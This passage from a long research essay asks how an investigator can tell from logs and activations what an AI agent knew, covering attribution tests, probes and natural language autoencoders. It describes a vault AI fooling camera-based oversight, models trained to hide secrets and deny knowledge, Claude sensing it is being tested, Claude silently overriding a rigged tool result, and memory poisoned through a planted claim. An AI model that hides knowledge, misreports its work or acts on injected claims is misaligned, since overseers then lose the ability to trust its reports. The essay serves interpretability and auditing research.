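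The difference was larger in a test on stocks. Claude chose the 20 most attractive investments from about 500 large American companies, using figures on price, growth, profitability and dividends. When it could also see the ticker symbols, an average of seven of the 20 picks changed over five runs.

Some of these differences could be due to chance, because a model may give two different lists for the same table. The cancer tests used only one run of each version. Comparing two coded runs would show how much the lists vary by chance. Still, some stocks moved in the same direction in four of the five runs, and chance wouldn't explain why Claude's reasons for choosing KRAS included facts that weren't in the table.

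Hiding a name doesn't always hide what it refers to. A smartphone company worth $3 trillion is obviously Apple, even if a code replaces its name. Cuccarese rescaled the stock figures within each industry to make companies harder to recognize. The KRAS example may have the same problem. According to the paper, a mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer practically identifies KRAS, and the row for Gene_088 gave the frequency as 42.1%. If Claude recognized the gene from that figure, the comparison understates how much Claude relied on memory.

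We could replace "Lisbon" with "City 7" in all of the office agent's documents. If the agent still concludes that the meeting is in City 7, the memos are enough for that conclusion. It should no longer be able to say that the meeting is in Portugal's capital, unless something else reveals the city, such as a street address in the appendix. But this wouldn't show how the agent reached its original answer, when it could see the name.

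### Deleting parts of the context

Deleting text seems the most direct way to find out whether an answer depended on it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this with many random deletions. ContextCite, their method, splits the context into sentences and creates versions in which each sentence has an even chance of being left out. For each version, it computes the probability p that the model would give its original answer. It then looks for weights w₁, …, w_d that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

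log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_dv_d,

where vᵢ is 1 if the version includes sentence i and 0 if it doesn't. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the answer, and b is a constant. The method favors solutions in which most of the weights are zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. One example needed just 32 random versions of a context with 98 sentences.

A sentence with a large weight made the original answer more likely, even if the model misread that sentence. If the answer came from memory, no sentence should get a large weight. But ContextCite scored 0.507, about the same as guessing, when Abbas and colleagues used it to detect claims that one Qwen model made from memory.

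Attribution is harder when the context contains the same fact more than once, as it often does. Suppose only Memo 1 names the city, and the log-odds of "Lisbon" are 4 with the memo and −4 without it, which are probabilities of about 98% and 2%. The memo then has a weight of 8. Now suppose Memo 3 also names the city, and either memo is enough to bring the log-odds up to 4. If we delete only one of them, nothing changes, so each seems irrelevant. Random deletions work better because they sometimes remove both. In versions that include Memo 1, the log-odds are always 4. In versions without it, Memo 3 is present half the time, so the log-odds average 0. Memo 1 therefore gets a weight of 4, and so does Memo 3, whichever memo the model actually used.

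*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that real documents often state the same fact in several places. In one report, a poll result of 92% appears in a chart, in the text beside it, and again in another chart and sentence 27 pages later. For about one in five questions in a standard test of long documents, the document contained an extra copy of a required fact that the test didn't list as a source. On such documents, ContextCite gave the listed source only about a third of the score it would give a sole source.

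Yuan and colleagues also covered parts of the pages with gray boxes (or removed the text, for a model that reads only text) and asked four models the same questions again. Of the answers that had been correct, between 41% and 56% stayed correct when only the listed source was hidden but became wrong when every known copy of the fact was hidden. A test that hid only the listed source would have wrongly suggested that these answers didn't depend on the document. Hiding every copy shows whether an answer depends on the fact being in the document, but they note that no combination of deletions can show which copy the model read.

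*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) removes one document at a time, generates a new answer, and scores the change from 0 to 1. Eighty percent of the score depends on how many words the old and new answers share, and the rest on which documents they cite. The system then compares the scores with the model's citations. Cited documents with high scores count as used. The system also labels cited documents that seem to have had little influence and uncited documents that had influence.

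The paper gives one worked example. A small Qwen model received ten documents and had to say whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited the two right documents. According to the system, one of these had little influence on the answer, while seven documents that the model hadn't cited did influence it. The scores behind these labels make the mismatch less convincing. They measure how much the answer changed when a document was removed, and they averaged 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so the lowest was at least about 0.65. Removing any document apparently changed most of the wording or the citations, and the system labeled each document relative to the others. A score based on shared words can also be high when the new answer means the same as the old one. The researchers ran the system on 7,405 questions, but they turned off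 the removal test in that run to save computing time.

Faizan and Alharthi prove that when a model strongly favors one next word at each step and always picks the most likely one, if removing a document changes the answer, it must have substantially changed the model's probabilities. But the probabilities can also change substantially without changing the answer. Removing a document might lower the probability of "Lisbon" from 90% to 60%, and the model would still answer "Lisbon".

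### When the memo and the weights are each enough

Suppose the model in the contract example did learn about the signing from the news. In the notation of provenance polynomials, the support for "Lisbon" is m1 + w, where m1 is Memo 1 and w is what the weights contain about the signing. If we delete the memo, the agent still answers "Lisbon" because w is left. The same would happen if we could train the model without the news reports, because m1 would be left. Only removing both would stop the agent from answering "Lisbon". These tests show that the agent needs at least one of the two sources, but the results would be the same whichever one it had used.

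Changing the memo to say "Porto" looks more promising, because the two sources then support different answers. But the result depends on how the agent handles the disagreement, and the table shows four ways it might do so.

| How the agent works | Where "Lisbon" originally came from | Answer without the memo | Answer without the fact in the weights | Answer if the memo says "Porto" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
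| Copies the memo, and uses memory only if there is no memo | Memo | Lisbon | Lisbon | Porto |
| Uses memory, and reads the memo only if it remembers nothing | Weights | Lisbon | Lisbon | Lisbon |
| Copies the memo unless memory contradicts it | Memo | Lisbon | Lisbon | Lisbon |
| Uses memory unless the memo contradicts it | Weights | Lisbon | Lisbon | Porto |

Substituting "Porto" for "Lisbon" in the memo shows which source the agent follows when the memo and its weights conflict, but the investigator wants to know which source it used when they agreed. If the agent now answers "Porto", it may have copied "Lisbon" from the original memo, or it may have remembered the city and seen that the memo agreed. If it still answers "Lisbon", it may have ignored the memo, or it may have relied on the original and rejected only the altered version.

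Substitution is still useful when the weights contain nothing about the signing, because an agent that switches to "Porto" must then have got the city from the memo. The source is harder to identify for the 191 claims on which the Qwen model followed an edited passage even though its weights contained the original value. Its answer before the edit could have come from the passage or the weights.

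A neural network may not work in any of these four ways. The memo and the weights could both raise the probability of "Lisbon", and then it would be wrong to attribute the answer to only one of them. We would need to look inside the model to tell these possibilities apart. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a probe that attributed 87.1% of answers to the context when either source was enough, but they had no independent way to check those labels.

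If the investigator only wants to know whether the agent could have given the right city, the source may not matter. To find out whether the agent took in the memo, the investigator would do better to ask about something the weights couldn't supply, such as the meeting's room number, if the memo gives one. A correct answer would show that the agent can use that part of the memo, but not that "Lisbon" came from the memo.

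### Information that models receive but fail to use

Questions about facts that appear only in the context are the clearest test of whether a model has taken in the context. If the model can't answer one, the fact's presence in the log doesn't show that the model could use it.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested five models on problems they could usually solve. They put the necessary information at the start of the context and the question at the end, with irrelevant text in between. In separate runs, they asked two of the models to repeat the information and the question word for word. With about 30,000 tokens in the context, a version of Llama 3.1 repeated both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy in solving the problems was 24.2% lower than with a short context.

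The irrelevant text didn't have to contain words. In one example, the model was given that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1, and that x3 is x2 plus 46. It found x3 when the question followed immediately. With 25,000 spaces in between, it correctly worked out that x2 is 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't find x3. An agent's ability to recite an entry therefore doesn't prove that it could have used the entry to solve a problem.

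The effect of the spaces varied greatly between the leading models of the time. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 percentage points on any of the four tasks, while Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions with 30,000 spaces. Gemini got better at one set of math problems. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reported that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as their inputs grew. Chroma sells software that selects what to put in a model's context, so it has an interest in this result, but the finding agrees with independent work.

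Newer models still have the problem, though its size depends heavily on the task. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested a model called Jev, which chooses from a fixed set of answers. Its accuracy was 93.5% on examples with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but 74.5% on examples with around 20,000, though the longer examples may also have been harder in other ways. The paper also grouped results on another set of questions by where the sentence supporting each answer appeared in the context. Jev and two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, all did worst when that sentence was near the middle.

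Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and other models lists of words about 128,000 tokens long. In one task, a model had to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. The models did well on several of the easier tasks but much worse on harder ones, such as lists with near misses in which only two words were out of order. In another task, most models did worse when asked for every matching sequence instead of just one, although each list contained only one, so the right answer was the same. Opus 4.6 did better when asked for every match. An agent that can run programs could solve all of these tasks with a few lines of code, so the results are better evidence of what a model can do by reading alone.

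Agents also build up long histories as they work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, describes research from 2025 in which web agents with a short history succeeded at 40% to 50% of tasks. When the same tasks came in the middle of a longer history, the success rate could fall below 10%, even though the information the agents needed was still in the context.

The effects are much smaller in a large collection of ordinary questions. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models on 6,550 questions about contexts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They removed questions that a model could answer without the context, which reduces the chance that the weights supplied the answers. For each question, they measured how much of the text was relevant, how many reasoning steps the answer required, and how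 widely the relevant parts were spread. The measure of spread is

dispersion = (irrelevant text between the first and last relevant parts) / (all irrelevant text).

For the same type of question, the expected score was about 2.0 percentage points lower at the 75th percentile of context length than at the 25th when dispersion was high, and about 1.1 points lower when dispersion was low. These are associations, and other differences between the questions could explain some of them.

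An investigator can estimate dispersion from a log. If both memos arrived before the sixty-page appendix, the two sentences that give the meeting place are close together, and dispersion is near 0. If the appendix arrived between the memos, almost all the irrelevant text separates the sentences, and dispersion is near 1. The entries are the same in both cases, but the agent is somewhat more likely to miss the connection in the second.

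## Finding knowledge in a model's internal states

The investigator could also look inside the model instead of working from its inputs and outputs. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often thousands long, for every token. Whatever the model takes from its context has to pass through these activations, so they may show whether the office agent ever connected its two memos.

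This approach still depends on the input record. Agents don't normally save activations, so the investigator has to recompute them by running the same model on the same text. That requires the complete context, which OpenClaw doesn't keep, and the model's weights, which the developers of the leading commercial models don't release.

*InversionView* (2024), which introduces a method for reading activations, defines the information in an activation as the set of inputs that would produce it. Epistemic logic defines knowledge in much the same way, by the situations an agent can't tell apart. If an activation would be the same with "Porto" in the memo instead of "Lisbon", nobody can recover the city from it. But an activation can contain information that the model never uses, like the imprint on the computer's case in Flint's example.

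### The diamond in the vault

The easiest way to find out what a model knows is to ask it, but its answers may not match the information it acts on. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report its latent knowledge, the information it can use internally but doesn't express in its answers.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that operates a vault protecting a diamond. One part, the predictor, uses camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. A plan too complicated for people to follow might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that everything looks normal. Extra cameras would help only until the system found a plan that made the footage from all of them look normal. The predictor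 must have taken the tampering into account in some form, or it couldn't have predicted the footage.

An obvious remedy is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal computations. But people can supply correct training answers only for situations they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
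- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and gives that answer.

The two reporters give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so the training data can't be used to tell them apart. When the footage is fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. Mistakes in the training answers favor the human simulator because it reproduces them.

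An investigator could run into the same problem. Suppose a developer trains an agent to report what it knew, and auditors grade its reports against the log. The agent might learn to report whatever an auditor would conclude from the log, even where that differed from what it knew.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method for which nobody could think of a counterexample. Most experiments have only tried to find out what researchers can recover from existing models.

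### Training and testing a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a given piece of information from a model's activations. A researcher can use one to look for a difference between the activations for true and false statements.

1. Collect statements whose truth is known, such as "Lisbon is in Portugal" and "Lisbon is in Norway".
2. Run the model on each statement and save its activation h at the last token in one layer.
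3. Find weights w and a constant b for which p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones.
4. Test the probe on new statements, preferably about other subjects.

The model's weights stay the same throughout. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far each activation lies in that direction.

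High accuracy on the test shows that the activations differ between the two groups, but not why. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model, each to keep one of five words secret. Probes identified the secret word almost perfectly, even while a copy was responding to an unrelated request. But activations from the same copies appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the copy. Bersia and Gaintseva therefore treat the result on unrelated requests as a lasting trace of the fine-tuning, not as evidence that the model was using the word.

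### Looking for truth without labels

Probes that learn from human labels have the same weakness as the reporter in the vault. They may learn to detect what people believe. In 2022, Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. For each yes-or-no question, it creates two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "yes", and then looks for a probe that makes this quantity small:

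[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second term keeps the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13. On ten sets of questions and six models, the method was about 4% more accurate on average than asking the models directly.

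However, many things besides truth come in consistent pairs. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that a probe can get a perfect score by sorting questions into two groups in any way at all. For example, a probe could give x⁺ a probability of 1 and x⁻ a probability of 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and do the opposite when the number is odd. Both terms would then be zero for every question. In experiments, they added one of two irrelevant words to each text, and the method often detected which word had been added instead of the answer. When the text included a character's opinion, the method could detect that opinion.

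In the same year, Levinstein and Herrmann tested this method and one that used labels, and found that probes trained on plain statements often did badly on the same statements with a "not" in them. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained much of this failure in 2024. They found one direction in the activations that separates true from false in both plain and negated statements, and another that reverses when a statement is negated. A probe trained only on plain statements mixes the two directions, so its training data has to include negated statements. Including them makes probes more reliable on simple facts, but doesn't help with facts that people can't label. Much of the later research uses labels again, while other projects train language models to describe activations in words.

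### Answers that a model recognizes but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to test whether models know more facts than they express. They define knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. For a question q, take every pair made up of a correct answer a and a plausible wrong answer ã. If S is a method of scoring answers with information from the model, then

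K = the share of these pairs in which S(q, a) > S(q, ã).

The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording. A random ranking would give K = 0.5 on average, and K = 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

K depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the probabilities the model gives to words. The researchers tried three: the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal methods can also use activations, and the researchers used a probe for this. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method ranks answers better than any external one.

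One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows how three of the methods scored six answers from the model Gemma 2.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
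| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks every pair correctly, so K = 1. But K doesn't measure how high the scores are. The probe gave even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, so an investigator who used it to judge that answer alone would have concluded that the answer was probably wrong.

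The full study tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For every question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and had another model mark them. They added the reference answer if it wasn't in the sample. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one.

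For all three models and all four kinds of question, the probe ranked answers better than any external method. The average relative gap was 40%, which would be the gap if, for example, the probe put 84% of pairs in the right order and an external method put 60%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. With 99 wrong answers, a random ranking would do this only 1% of the time. The result also shows that the probe did more than recognize likely answers, because it ranked these unlikely ones first. It could have learned only to recognize likely answers, since its training paired the model's preferred answer with a less likely one.

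The comparison still favors the probe somewhat, because only the probe learned from labeled examples. The definition also requires the internal method to beat every possible external method, but the study tried only three. A better prompt might close some of the gap.

It matters to an investigator whether the agent could have used the answer. When the probe chose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when the researchers made sure the correct answer was among the choices. Without this help, the model would have kept giving the wrong answer, so it makes sense to say that its activations contained the information, but less sense to say that the model knew the answer when it acted.

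### Recovering planted secrets

Researchers can test these methods more strictly by training models to use information that the researchers have chosen. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three types of model to use a secret without revealing it. The first gives hints about a word, such as "gold", that it never writes. The second follows coded instructions in its prompt but does not disclose them. The third gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) while denying that it knows the user's gender. The secret word and the user's gender never appear in the training text, so the models had to infer them.

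A smaller model then had to guess each secret. The researchers gave it clues from the first model's activations, such as the words a middle layer would predict if it were the last one. With ordinary prompts, these clues usually helped. As a control, the researchers took the same kind of clues from the original models, which had no secrets, and these barely helped.

But writing the beginning of a reply, such as "My secret is", and letting the model continue was simpler and worked better. This method and a similar one that starts the user's message revealed the coded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Methods based on activations did worse when the prompt asked for the secret directly, because a model can refuse without representing the secret in its activations. So a fact may still be in the weights even if an investigator finds no trace of it in the activations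 for one reply.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. They inserted the activations into the oracle's prompt and asked, for example, what secret word had been planted in the other model. They trained the oracle on about a million easier examples, in which it identified the sentiment of a text or predicted the words before or after the text. None of these examples used activations from a model with a planted secret.

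On the models built by Cywiński and colleagues, the oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on activations. For coded instructions, the rates were 59% and 52%. The oracle usually gave an answer even when it had little evidence, because nobody had trained it to express uncertainty.

Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles did worse when they were trained on the model they would later examine. On one set of models that gave hints about their secret words, a standard oracle named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same word only 35%. Probes could still find the word in these oracles' activations even when it was missing from their answers.

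### When the reader supplies the knowledge

A model that reads another model's activations can also report facts that the other model never learned. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model the original text and the question from a standard test for such readers, but no activations. It answered 64% correctly on average, the same as a trained reader that had the activations. A good score on this test therefore doesn't show that the reader learned anything from the other model beyond the text.

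They then invented people with made-up countries, foods and games. When the target model had learned these facts and the reader hadn't, the reader scored zero. In another test, only the reader had learned the facts, and it answered correctly in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the kind of fact. Those answers can't have come from the target. Presumably the reader recovered the person's name from the activations and recalled the fact itself.

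Better training helps to some extent. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test in which the oracles could not get the answer from the person's name or their own knowledge. The oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly for openly available models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, so they recovered some facts from the targets' weights. But the fine-tuned target models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly.

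A capable reader could recover both memos from the office agent's activations, work out that the meeting is in Lisbon, and report this as the agent's conclusion even if the agent never worked it out. Complex probes carry a similar risk. If two parts of an activation each contain a 0 or a 1, a small neural network can compute whether they differ, even if the model never compared them. A linear probe can't do this from those two numbers alone, which is one reason researchers prefer simple probes.

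### Descriptions that nobody has labeled

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published in May 2026 by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a method that needs no prepared questions. The method trains two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared difference between the original activation and the reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

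Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports using the method to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. The descriptions showed such signs on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding test, and 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude would do things like delete important files, though Claude never voiced any suspicion in the second test. The rate in real conversations was below 1%. In another comparison, the method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing tests. The method also missed cases in a simulated blackmail scenario, where Claude voiced suspicion more often than the descriptions showed it, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

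The method also helped an auditing agent find the motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts using the method, compared with less than 3% using only other tools.

The descriptions contain many errors. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about a text's general theme were right, but only 24% of claims about specific details were. The post also tests whether accurate reconstruction requires accurate descriptions. Before the main training, both copies normally learn from Claude's guesses about what a model might be representing. For a small Qwen model, the researchers replaced these with deliberately false guesses. The resulting pair recovered 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for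 a normal pair, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal pair's claims were plausible.

This may be partly because the false descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which seems to matter most for the reconstruction. The Qwen model was small and dated, so the figures may not carry over to Claude, but they do show that a description can be false even when the reconstruction succeeds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across several tokens and checking them with other methods.

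### What it would take to call it a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four standards for deciding when something inside a model counts as a belief (*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024). We can apply them to the office agent's supposed belief that the meeting is in Lisbon.

- Accuracy: when the agent has good information about where meetings are, what we read from its activations should usually be correct.
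- Coherence: the activations shouldn't represent the meeting as being in Lisbon and also in Oslo.
- Uniformity: the agent should represent truth in the same way for meetings, contracts and other subjects.
- Use: what the agent does should depend on the representation.

A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that a model holds a belief, because the probe can be right for the wrong reason. Contrast-consistent search showed why coherence isn't enough either. The probe should also work uniformly across subjects, at least to some degree, because researchers can't label every subject in advance. These standards are for people who want to find beliefs inside a model. Some philosophers define belief by behavior and don't require an internal representation.

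Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in an activation by changing the activation and checking whether the model's behavior changes as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme that Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete with "rabbit". They took a description of the model's activation, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", and made matching edits throughout. They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. About half the time, the line then ended in "mouse" or "house".

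Such an edit might only make the model more likely to write a word that the edit contains. Another experiment avoided this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number, but a line of code in the instructions indicated a reward for even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description, Claude gave odd numbers much more often, and the edit had a larger effect than a random change to the activation. Since the edit replaced only that word, it probably changed information that Claude was using to choose a number.

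If an edit has no effect, the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or token. When they replaced the activation in the rhyme instead of adding the difference, Opus 4.6 didn't change its answer. The same kind of replacement consistently changed Haiku 3.5's answer when they used a layer known to matter for its rhymes.

The same methods can help explain why an agent's answer disagrees with its log. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that figure. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, supported this account. Claude had apparently noticed the conflict,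 because the descriptions also referred to an incorrect result, though only at the point where it gave its answer. An investigator with only the log couldn't have told whether Claude had overlooked the tool's result or disregarded it.

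## What a record of inputs does establish

The log from the rigged arithmetic test would still have been useful. It showed that the tool returned 492, so Claude's answer of 491 had no support from the tool, whatever Claude made of the result. Without finding out what the agent knew, an investigator can use a log to establish what the agent had access to, which of its statements have a source, and whether two apparent sources are really one. That is often enough. If the office agent writes to a client, "You asked us to meet in Porto," the investigator first needs to find out whether the client asked for that.

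### Stored statements and supported statements

*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) deals with statements about an agent's past, its user, or their interactions. In the paper's example, an agent reads an untrusted document containing a hidden claim that the user prefers to share data publicly. When the agent later condenses its notes, it saves the claim to the user's profile without the source. In another session, the agent finds the entry and tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly." The preference was in the agent's memory, but the user never stated it.

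He and Yu's remedy is to give every stored claim a type. Each claim also has links to whatever it came from, a period during which it holds, and a list of who may see it. The types fall into three groups:

- Grounded claims are events the system observed directly and reports from an identified sender.
- Derived claims include the results of fixed calculations and interpretations of earlier memories.
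- Unverified claims include unchecked search results, hypotheses and whatever the model supplies from its weights.

The grounded group excludes anything that depends on an unverified claim, so the stranger's line stays unverified no matter how often the agent summarizes it. For the office agent, Memo 1 would be a report from its sender, and "the meeting is in Lisbon" would be a derived claim linked to both memos.

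This separates what the model can generate from what the agent has accepted evidence for. If the company switches to a newer model trained on news of the contract signing, the agent can say more about the signing, but its set of accepted claims stays the same.

Before a message goes out, the software extracts its claims and checks each one. It releases a claim unchanged only if the claim exactly matches a stored one that has enough support and is still current, the recipient is allowed to see it, and the wording includes any necessary qualification. If the stored claims have changed since the agent wrote the message, the software normally checks the message again. When a claim has no support, the agent can reply that it has no record of the matter, which doesn't mean the claim is false.

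He and Yu tested the check on 24 cases. In 19 of them, the software shouldn't release the claim as it stood, and in the other five the claim was legitimate. A rule that trusted everything in storage released all 19 unsafe claims, and one that checked only source labels released 18. The full check released none. It blocked 17 and reported the conflict between sources in the other two. It also released all five legitimate claims. However, He and Yu wrote the cases themselves, as structured data, and no language model took part. The result therefore shows that the program follows its rules, but not that software could find every such claim in ordinary prose, which is probably the hardest part. A claim can also pass every check and still be false if an identified sender was mistaken.

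### Many reports from one source

In one of the unsafe cases, several records seemed to confirm each other but all came from the same chat session. He and Yu treat two claims as independent only if tracing them back leads to original sources with no overlap. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that the reports alone can't settle this. (In a Sybil attack, one participant pretends to be many.)

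Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and a report with a 70% chance of being right says yes. A second report agrees. If it is a copy of the first, the probability of "yes" is still 0.7. If its author investigated independently and is equally reliable, the probability is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.845.

The two reports look the same in both cases. Anyone who sees only the reports has to give the same probability in both, and will be off by at least 0.072 in one of them.

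The same problem affects the three memos about Lisbon. The earlier figure of 0.86, the chance that at least one derivation rests on correct memos, holds only if all three memos are independent. If Memo 3's author worked out the city from Memos 1 and 2, the third memo adds nothing and the chance is 0.72. The polynomial m1·m2 + m3 is right only if it leaves out none of Memo 3's sources.

Extra reports from one source can still help, because a second reader may catch what the first one missed. In Bara's model, a document differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², and each reading of it adds an error with variance ν². If the reading errors are independent, the average of m readings has an error variance of

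σ² + ν²/m.

More readings reduce the second term but not the first, since they all inherit the document's own error.

To test this on a real model, Bara had a small language model read invented memos about fictional companies and estimate each company's quarterly revenue from three figures. Bara then combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate per company, the range contained the true revenue for 94.0% of 300 companies. With 32 estimates from the same memo, that fell to 26.3%, because the range had become much narrower while the estimates were hardly more accurate. A method that allowed for the shared memo stayed between 85.0% and 94.0%. When Bara used 16 estimates from 16 independent memos, both methods reached 92.7%.

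Even the better method was somewhat overconfident, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. The errors in separate readings of the same memo had a correlation of about 0.72. By Bara's estimates, a single report would typically be off by about 87, on a scale where the average revenue was 500, and more readings would not reduce this error below about 79. If the reading errors had been independent, the typical error would have approached 50 as readings were added.

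Similar wording doesn't reliably show that reports share a source. Bara had a program estimate the number of sources behind four reports by grouping those with similar explanations. The program's count changed by 1.43 on average when only the style of the explanations changed, but by just 0.04 when the true number of sources went from one to four.

A log that links each report to its sources would let us count the independent sources correctly, as long as the links are complete. But two documents with separate entries may both depend on a rumor that nobody logged. The model's weights are another unlogged source. Bara points out that a model told only to paraphrase a report may correct it or add to it using information from its weights. Two agents that run on the same model may also agree after reading different documents because of what the model learned in training.

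Bara used fictional companies to avoid this and checked that it worked. When the model was given only a company's name, its revenue estimates had 5.1 times the error of always guessing the average, and their correlation with the true figures was just 0.165.

### When "never given it" supports "doesn't know it"

If no entry in the log contains a certain fact, that is good evidence that the agent doesn't know it, provided that nothing reached the agent outside the log and that the weights and the other inputs reveal little about the fact. This follows from the complete-record argument, which showed that an agent can't know anything that its starting state and inputs leave open. The agent might still guess correctly, and the chance of that varies greatly from one fact to another.

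Suppose a computer creates a password of 128 random bits after the model's training ends. The weights can't contain it, and no general knowledge makes one password more likely than another. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so trying them all at a billion guesses per second would take about 10²² years. If the two conditions hold, the investigator can safely conclude that the agent doesn't know the password.

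A random four-digit door code also can't be in the weights, but a single guess has one chance in 10,000 of being right. If 10,000 agents each guess once at random, the chance that at least one of them is right is about 63%, and an agent that can keep guessing will eventually find the code.

Suppose a confidential memo names the city of the company's next annual meeting, and public records show that seven of the last ten meetings were in Lisbon. An agent that never received the memo might reasonably put the chance of Lisbon at 70%. The agent doesn't know the city, but withholding the memo has done very little to keep it secret.

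We can also reason in the other direction, from a correct answer to a gap in the log. Suppose the investigator starts with a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the fact reached the agent through an unlogged channel, in which case the agent would certainly answer correctly. If q is the chance of a correct first guess without such a channel, the probability of the channel after a correct answer is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999q).

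| Fact | Chance of a correct first guess (q) | Probability of an unlogged channel after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random 128-bit password | About 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | Practically 100% |
| Random four-digit code | 0.0001 | 91% |
| City suggested by public records | 0.7 | 0.14% |

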